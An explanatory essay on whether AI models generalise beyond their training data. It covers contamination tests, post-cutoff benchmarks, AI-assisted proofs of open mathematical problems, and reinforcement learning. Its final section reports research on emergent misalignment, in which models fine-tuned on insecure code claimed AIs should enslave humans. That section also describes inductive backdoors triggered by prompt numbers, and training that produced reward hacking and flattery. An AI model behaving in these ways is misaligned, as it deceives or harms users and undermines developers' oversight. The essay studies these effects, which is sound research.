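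Only the small model's training has a clear boundary. Suresh and colleagues also added typos to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. They describe these inputs as out-of-distribution too, but text from the web is full of typos, so the results show that these models are fragile without showing that typos are outside their training. As with the letter strings, the method's weakness is that small models may not behave like large ones.

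### Removing data and retraining

A second method starts with a large training set, removes everything of a chosen kind and trains a new model on the rest. The best-known examples use CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million pairs from the web, and other researchers trained versions on LAION-400M, a public dataset of about the same size. CLIP is unusually good at recognising sketches, which researchers had used as an OOD test for models trained on ImageNet photographs. But LAION-400M contains many sketches, including near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in the standard sketch test.

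Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that similarity to the training data predicts accuracy. CLIP correctly labelled 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in training and up to 69% of those with duplicates. They then removed 8.3 million images from a version of the training data with about 200 million, taking out every image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet photograph did. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They would have expected about 14% from a model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs. They concluded that close matches could not explain most of CLIP's success.

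A year later, much of the same team reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The 2023 experiment had removed sketches of dogs that looked like the test sketches of dogs, but had left many other sketches, paintings and cartoons in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from "renditions" such as drawings and clip art. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and measured its accuracy on test sets that they had cleaned in the same way:

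| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The two studies are compatible because they removed different images from the training data. CLIP doesn't need near-copies of the test sketches, but it does need images in a similar style. Whether it "generalises to sketches" therefore depends on whether "outside the training data" means new drawings or a new style of picture.

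The method's reliability depends on how thorough the removal is. In 2023 the team chose not to test a whole style because they could not say where one ends. It was unclear, for example, whether a photograph of a tattoo should count as a sketch. The later study put such cases in an "ambiguous" category and left them out. It set its classifiers so that 98% of the images they accepted as natural were natural, which still allows about a million exceptions among 57 million. Retraining is also expensive and requires access to the data.

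Removing a whole group of examples from the training data may still leave the important information in place. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 tests in which models had to predict properties of materials after training without a group of them, such as all those containing magnesium. They focused on formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements. In one database, a neural network achieved an $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, for 85% of the omitted elements, and a much simpler model did so for 68%.

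Li and colleagues explain that most of these tests were really within the training range. The models represent an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so they can learn most of what they need about magnesium from similar elements. On a map of the network's internal representations, 76% of the magnesium materials were in regions that the training data covered well. Only 13% of the oxygen materials were, and for the other 87% the $R^2$ was close to zero. The training range also included 92% of the materials with five or more elements, although other researchers had presented success on these materials as an emergent ability of large models.

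This map may be misleading because it compresses many dimensions into two. Balestriero and colleagues tested eight similar techniques on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, yet in the resulting pictures many looked as if they were inside. But Li and colleagues also found that more training data reduced errors on materials within the range and often did not reduce them on materials outside it. In one case, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials, none containing hydrogen, made errors on materials with hydrogen five times as large. So the map seems to capture a real difference, even if its geometry is unreliable.

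### Searching for copies and paraphrases

Retraining a large language model for every test is impractical. It is easier to search its training data for the test questions, which researchers call checking for contamination. Developers typically look for long stretches of identical text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that this can miss paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions of the same question.

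In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such disguised copies in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pre-training data for texts similar in meaning to test questions, then had another model judge whether the closest matches posed essentially the same problem. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. Olmo's developers had missed these copies and have since removed them.

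A match doesn't show that the model benefited from it, so Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in each of three benchmarks. The table shows its accuracy on the other half, and on a related benchmark that they used for comparison:

| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After disguised copies | Related benchmark, before and after disguised copies |
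|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, then 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1%, then 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 55.3%, then 67.0% |

Training Olmo 3 on disguised copies of MuSR questions raised its score by about 20 points on MuSR questions left out of that training, but not on a related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, though the evidence for that description is mixed. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, so a small improvement there would have been hard to detect. With MBPP, the improvement did carry over to a related benchmark, and with ZebraLogic, training on disguised copies did not help at all.

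They also tested a more realistic proportion of copies, with four disguised copies of each practised MuSR question among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised questions than models trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without the copies got worse during training.

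A deeper problem is deciding what counts as a copy. Spiesberger and colleagues include any training example from which a model could learn to solve the test question, even one that poses a more general problem. By that standard, a textbook explanation of the right method could count as contamination. Someone who thinks that generalising means learning the underlying rule would call it a success if a model trained on that explanation then solved the question. The search can show that a question was not new in substance, but whether solving it required generalisation depends on what one means by the word.

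Finding no match in the training data does little to show that something lies outside it. In the harder programming test, the model that judged the matches missed 30% of one type of match. For most leading models, outsiders can't search the training data at all because they don't have it.

### Questions from after the cutoff

The only method that works without access to the training data is to test the model on questions written after the developers collected that data, because the model cannot have memorised the answers.

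Many studies find that models do worse on newer questions. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on Java programming problems was 52.0% for those from before its training cutoff and 32.8% for later ones. For Scala problems, the rates were 35.8% and 21.6%. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on forecasting questions resolved before their cutoffs, whose outcomes could have been in their training data. The models' ranking also changed on a set of 94 questions without this contamination, 48 from the original 208 and 46 new ones. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth.

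Accuracy could also fall because the newer questions are harder or the facts have changed. *LiveClin* (2026) found that GPT-5 scored nearly 10 points lower on medical cases published after its cutoff, and *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 32 of 38 models did worse on recent cases. Both attribute the decline to a mixture of contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but comparing dates can't separate the two. In the programming study, GPT-4o's scores in OCaml and Haskell did not fall, which is some evidence that the later problems were not simply harder. But those scores were already low and had less room to fall.

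*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published scientific findings, compared tasks of similar difficulty and found no consistent advantage for the older ones. An agent using the model o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the model's training cutoff and 42.1 on later ones, but on hard tasks it scored 12.2 before the cutoff and 20.1 after. With only 40 tasks and widely varying scores, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of contamination.

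A model's stated cutoff date can also be misleading. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got a perfect score on a physics olympiad exam from July 2025. The model's stated cutoff was January 2025, but Google released the model in February 2026. A stated cutoff usually applies to pre-training, and developers may use newer material in later training stages. The release date is therefore a safer boundary. Even then, a test stays new only for models that already exist. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that its evaluation texts need regular replacement because later models may train on them.

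A test question's recent date guarantees only that the exact question is new. A programming problem written tomorrow may have the same solution as one from 2015, and a model trained on the old problem will solve the new one easily. Ruling this out requires searching the training data, which only the developer can do for most leading models.

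## Whether AI proofs of open problems count as generalising beyond training

In 2026, AI systems proved several famous open results in mathematics. A newly written test question may have an old solution, but nobody had solved these problems before, so the training data could not have contained a published proof and the systems' proofs were new. It is less clear whether the systems went beyond what their training had rewarded, or whether the models deserve all the credit.

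### Where the methods came from

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model produced the proof. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they finished about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them.

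OpenAI's staff steered this work. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof, and also set easier problems. When some agents showed that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down, staff moved agents from other famous problems to this one and gave them the Euler result. They then used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass the best ideas between groups.

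OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later traced to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Working with several AI models, the two had proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They extended a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had used rougher forces. Buckmaster finds OpenAI's use of a force suspicious, because hardly anyone else was taking that route and a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to settle on it within days.

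OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. The idea could also have come from the official problem, since two of its four versions allow a force and staff assigned those two to some of the groups. But the company cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. If that happened, part of the approach was in the training data even though no published document contained it. The pair had not solved Navier–Stokes itself at that point, so their drafts could have supplied an approach but not the finished proof.

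The Riemann hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its predicted value. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, made with Anthropic's model Claude. By Alpöge's account, the argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and Claude then supplied steps in areas of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered. Rubinstein's draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists the published results that the proof uses. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Much of the material was thus available to any system with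 broad knowledge of the literature, but nobody had put it together.

The record elliptic curves relied more on an existing method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, and mathematicians look for solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are both fractions. One solution is $(3, 5)$, because $25 = 27 - 2$. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution, $(1.29, 0.383)$, and similar steps produce infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all but finitely many of its solutions this way. This curve has rank 1.

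Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the record rank was 28 from 2006 and 29 from 2024, and that AI-assisted searches then raised it to at least 30 and 31 in August 2026 and to at least 32 by November. All the new curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which slices a suitable surface to get promising curves. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about $10^{19}$ curves and found three with rank at least 32. Li has also found several other suitable surfaces, so the work was more than repetition. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and the mathematicians Quanta Magazine interviewed see no sign that any person or machine has the new idea needed to find out.

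### A new theorem under an old rule

A program can grade results like these without a known answer to compare them with. Andrej Dujella's record page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives one curve and 32 points on it. Anyone can check that the points satisfy the curve's equation and calculate whether they are independent.

Mathematicians use the programming language Lean to write proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks on Alpöge's proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. Two of those programs have been proved never to accept a false proof,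 assuming standard set theory. Only the first check needs human judgement, because no program can check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each attempt that passes such a checker and 0 for any other. The Riemann hypothesis is then a new problem scored by the same rule as the training problems. Even including it in training might not teach the model how to solve it, because if every attempt fails, they all earn 0 and the rewards don't favour any attempt over another.

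One can therefore argue that the proof is within the objective, because training rewarded valid proofs of formal statements and the system produced another. The checker defines success for every statement in the language, so nobody had to decide afterwards what would count, as they did with the red line and the yellow gem.

Taken literally, this argument is mistaken, because a task left out of training adds nothing to the training objective, even if the same rule could grade it. The rule defines success on that task without making it likely. For example, the agent that followed its partner through the spheres in the wrong order failed even though the reward rule had not changed.

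The opposing case is that distance from the training tasks matters more than the type of reward. A checker grades a one-line exercise and a famous conjecture in the same way, so someone who knows the rule still has almost no idea how hard the new case is. Alpöge's proof has about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code humans have written. A proof of that length looks remarkable given that the small models that learned short routes failed on longer ones.

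However, the proof's length exaggerates how far it is from training. Rubinstein counts 175,187 files, averaging about 97 lines each. A system can write a file of that size much as it would write any other, and the checker confirms that the files fit together. The route-finding models had no such checker when they had to join two halves they could solve separately. The choice of which files to write is better evidence of distance from training, though Alpöge contributed to that choice.

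The argument from the scoring rule does show that the result is weak evidence about properties a checker ignores, such as clarity. If only a checker scored proofs during training, a clear explanation would not have raised the score. A proof can be valid and impossible to follow. Torres reports that Alpöge released no conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The second version of Rubinstein's guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses, though the Lean code proves the theorem in full.

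It is not public whether a checker judged the model's work during training. OpenAI says it began training the model on 28 August and switched the agents to a further trained version partway through their work, but it does not describe the training tasks, data or rewards. The Lean proof does not settle the question, because OpenAI used another model, GPT-6 Astra, to produce it in a further 17 hours. The company may have trained the first model on formal proofs, on problems with numerical answers, on written proofs graded by a second model, or on some mixture. Public accounts of the Riemann proof describe how Alpöge worked with Claude, but not how Anthropic trained it.

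### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Even if researchers knew everything about the rewards, they would still disagree about what reinforcement learning does. Some think it can give a model new abilities. Others think it mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) could already produce occasionally.

They usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

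$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Because of this, a model can be better on a single attempt and worse on many. Take a test with two problems:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

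Training has made this model far more reliable on A and has cost it B altogether.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found something like this in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one or a few attempts at a problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points when each model had 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a fair probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems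 that a model could solve.

A high pass@k can come from luck. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the working by hand and found valid reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues used another model to judge the working and counted only attempts with both sound reasoning and a correct answer. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on AIME problems even at large $k$.

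Others replied that the training runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed to solve however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tasks that the starting model already did well, pass@k at large $k$ hardly improved or fell. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the comparison was not with a plain base model.

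In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used artificial problems to control what each stage of training contained. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when its tasks were a little beyond what the model could reliably do and pre-training had covered their basic ingredients. This would explain much of the disagreement, since a model has nothing to learn from tasks that are too easy and never earns a reward on tasks that are too hard. It doesn't follow that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities without limit. In the map experiments of Tong and colleagues (2026), accuracy still fell steeply on longer routes after reinforcement learning.

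The line between creating an ability and selecting one is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. If a proof has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole proof about once in 37,600 attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 0.7%, so in most experiments researchers would conclude that it lacks the ability. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. It could already do every step, but before training it almost never completed the proof. For long proofs, this kind of selection may be most of what mathematicians need.

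It also matters that an open problem with a reliable checker needs only one success, because a developer can then use an unreliable system and make many attempts, which a doctor with one patient cannot do. But pass@k doesn't describe OpenAI's 10,000 agents well, because their attempts were not independent. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, and staff gave them one another's intermediate results. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model with its base version, because the company has released neither.

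### Work that no program can grade

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. In the same post, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he adds that one could previously wonder whether the famous problems AI solved just happened to suit it, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

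This claim is about training methods, and it could be true even if no trained model carried its skill from one field to another, because developers could apply the same method separately to each field that has a test. If practising proofs made a model better at judging essays, that would be a different kind of generalisation.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

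The evaluation organisation METR has tested both kinds of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

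Models did worse when METR's tasks required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. According to the article, developers find reinforcement learning harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

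Yudkowsky includes AI research among testable things. Some of it is, since researchers can test whether a change makes a program faster. But AI research also involves deciding which evaluation is worth building, and the models fell short at that.

But some skill may carry over even when there is a gap between two kinds of task. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. A skill can spread from checkable work to open-ended work but improve more slowly there, so the gap widens even as both improve. Scoring may also hide some progress. If researchers ask only whether a design is useful, a nearly useful design counts the same as a poor one.

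Improvement on both kinds of task also would not show that practice on proofs had improved the model's judgement. A company may change the pre-training data, the model's size and the rewards between one public model and the next, and it may also use human preferences or a second model to grade open-ended work directly. To isolate the effect of practice on checkable tasks, researchers would have to take one model, train a copy of it only on those tasks, and have people compare the two models on work that no program grades, without knowing which model had produced it.

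Being able to check a proof doesn't make it easy to find. A proof that the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit would be as checkable as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a final check doesn't measure partial progress, so it offers little guidance until someone is close. Searching for high-rank curves suits a machine better because every curve gets a score, and a curve of rank 20 shows that the surface it was sliced from is worth slicing further.

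### Whose generalisation it is

The systems behind these results included much more than a trained model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that such additions can overcome limits that no adjustment of a model's parameters could. A model cannot state a fact that appeared after its training and that nothing in its input reveals, but a model that can search the web may find it. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{model}}$ be the inputs that the model can handle within some tolerated error after any practical adjustment, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{tools}}$ those that some sequence of outside resources can handle, with or without the model's help. The whole system can reach

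$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{system}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{model}} \cup \mathcal{R}_{\text{tools}}$$

which is larger than $\mathcal{R}_{\text{model}}$ whenever the resources add something that the parameters lack. Wang and colleagues admit that this is a tautology. The formula shows what a perfect choice of resources would make possible, and leaves out the hard part, which is whether the system will choose well.

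The answer also depends on what counts as part of the model. Wang and colleagues hold that a model's parameters can't do exact arithmetic on long numbers, but a model can do long multiplication if it writes out each step. They class breaking a problem into steps as an agentic strategy, so they would credit this ability to the system rather than the model. Most people would probably say that a model can multiply if it gets the right answer by writing out the steps itself.

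The question is more serious when the model can use a calculator or a stored copy of the internet. If an agent looks up a theorem and applies it, the theorem comes from outside the model's parameters, but the model still has to recognise that it is relevant. Similarly, when models wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code, Python did the bookkeeping and the model worked out how to use it. In such cases it seems fair to credit the model with choosing and combining the resources, and the whole system with the result.

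People were part of the system too. OpenAI's staff decided that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, and moved the agents to it. Alpöge chose the setting in which Claude made its advances. Elkies supplied the method for finding curves twenty years before the record-breaking searches. Wang and colleagues would call a system agentic only if it diagnoses how an input is unfamiliar, selects among several responses (including an update to its own parameters), uses outside resources and checks its output. At OpenAI, staff made some of these decisions, including the switch to a newly trained version of the model.

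The amount of search also matters. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. A person writing 1,000 tokens a day would need about 356,000 years to produce that many. Chollet's measure rewards learning from little experience, so a spectacular result reached this way could still show only modest efficiency, though that wouldn't matter to someone who only wants the theorem.

Less famous results may be better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance. Torres relays Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. A single prompt leaves much less room for a mathematician's ideas, though it can still set many agents to work.

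## Whether behaviour outside the objective can be predicted

A behaviour can be predictable even when the training objective does not determine it. The LSTMs that learned to check the nesting of brackets did so consistently, although counting the brackets would have scored just as well. With large language models, researchers have usually learned what such behaviour will be only by training a model and observing it, and they have often been surprised.

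### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer in the data was code with an undisclosed security flaw. On new requests of the same kind, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect.

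The model's behaviour had also changed outside coding. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. About 20% of the answers were harmful or malicious. These included dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never answered like this. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

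They compared this model with three others. One learned from similar requests answered with secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its data explicitly asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

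In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the version trained on insecure code began to show more signs of misalignment than the version trained on secure code after about 40 training steps. Both were still getting better at their tasks at that point, so stopping training early does not look like a simple remedy. A base model with no safety training also became misaligned, so safety training does not seem to be the cause.

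One explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same features inside the network, so training on one kind strengthens the others. Betley and colleagues cite work that used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code.

### Old bird names

Later experiments by some of the same researchers produced a similar spread without any bad behaviour in the data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the answer is an obsolete 19th-century name. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the 19th century. It said that the United States had 38 states and mentioned the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.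 In another experiment, a model that learned the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model that learned to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

They explain the bird result in terms of probability. Let $D$ be the training data and $M$ a possible version of the model. Then

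$$P(M\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid M)\,P(M)$$

where $P(M)$ measures how readily the network adopts that version before it sees the data. Suppose that a speaker from the 19th century gives an old name 90% of the time and a modern assistant does so 1% of the time. After 208 old names, the data favour the 19th-century version by a factor of $90^{208}$, or about $10^{406}$.

However, a version that is old-fashioned only about birds fits the data equally well, so the choice between the two depends entirely on $P(M)$. Betley and colleagues suggest that the bird-only version is more complex for the network. Its pre-training text contained many speakers from the 19th century, and presumably none who sounded like them only when someone mentioned birds. They also point to related work in which a narrow form of misalignment needed larger parameters than a broad form to do equally well in training.

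This is a reasonable explanation of the model's behaviour, but it would have been hard to use to predict that behaviour. Someone who had not seen the result could have argued just as plausibly that a habit learned from one question would not affect answers to others. Betley and colleagues also distinguish between explaining and predicting, and offer no general theory of which datasets will have broad effects.

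Models trained on the same data can generalise differently depending on the random seed. In another of their experiments, the model learned to imitate certain US presidents when the prompt contained that president's number in a fixed position. They then tested it with the numbers of presidents who were not in the training data. With some seeds the model never learned the pattern. With others it went from chance to perfect accuracy during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in the training loss.

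The model in that experiment combined facts from separate training examples without seeing them together in a prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it explains both useful inferences from new facts and false ones. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches a model that several people live in Lyon and speak French. If it then learns only that Ana lives in Lyon, it may correctly infer that she speaks French. But if the other people in the data also happened to play the oboe, the same process would lead the model to say that Ana does too.

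Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a single-layer transformer and traced it to gradient descent's tendency to prefer parameter matrices with a small nuclear norm, roughly those built from a few strong patterns. A model with such matrices learns to link two facts from few examples, whether one causes the other or they merely occurred together. The inductive bias is therefore known in this case, but predicting what a model will infer would still require finding every accidental link in its data.

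### How fixed formats distort the results

The rates in these experiments depend on how the researchers word their questions. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked their insecure-code models to reply in the form of Python code. This was true even of models that had seemed unaffected by the training.

Other researchers have argued that fixed formats can make such effects look smaller or larger than they are. If every training example opens with the same system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message), the model may learn the new behaviour mainly for conversations that open that way. A test with a different system prompt will then make the training look almost harmless, while a test with the same one can make behaviour that depends on the prompt look general.

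They fine-tuned fairly small models on bad medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). Broad misalignment was lower when training and testing used different bland system prompts than when both used the same one. In the insecure-code experiment, adding one irrelevant sentence to the start of every training example also reduced it substantially. These results come from single runs, and the pattern did not always hold. When the researchers taught a model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant sentences made both behaviours generalise further.

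The problem also affects tests of remedies. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards, which often keeps the behaviour from spreading. However, a request that is always worded the same way is also a fixed format. When the researchers reworded it in thousands of ways, most or all of the benefit disappeared in the three experiments on emergent misalignment. They could not determine how much of the original benefit came from the format, but they still think inoculation mainly works as intended when it works well. The same doubt applies to the control in which users asked for insecure code. The test questions contained no such request, so the model may have learned to misbehave only when a prompt contains one.

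Some system prompts confine a learned behaviour to themselves much more than others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught two small models four behaviours, such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. Before this training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more the learned behaviour was confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

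They then tested whether the distance itself mattered by training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would with no system prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Without this step, reward hacking learned under the playful prompt was 18.5 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. The step eliminated this gap, but for goblins it only reduced the gap from 61.9 points to 51.3, so distance explains some of the effect but leaves much of it unexplained.

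### Forecasting the spread

How far a behaviour spreads to new topics can be fairly regular once someone has measured it in several models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five language models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users on one topic, then measured how often they did so on other topics. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate on the training topic and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another. For a given pair of topics, they found that

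$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With $\alpha = -0.6$ and $\beta = 0.6$, for example, rates of 10%, 50% and 90% on the training topic would go with rates of 9%, 27% and 57% on the other.

Roughly the same line often fit the results across models, learning rates and lengths of training. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. Changing the usual training settings mostly moved a model along the line, so the spread shrank only if the model also learned less on the training topic. Training only the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice, but not for flattery.

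The line was less accurate for models that were not used to fit it. It explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. For one pair of topics, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer also needs results from both topics to fit the line, so they cannot use it to discover that training on birds will affect answers about the telegraph.

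*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder task of forecasting before any training. It collects over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of failure. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures such as deception and flattery. A forecaster's score is the chance that it gives a higher forecast to a case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading models given only a description of the case and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked about their own training scored 0.45.

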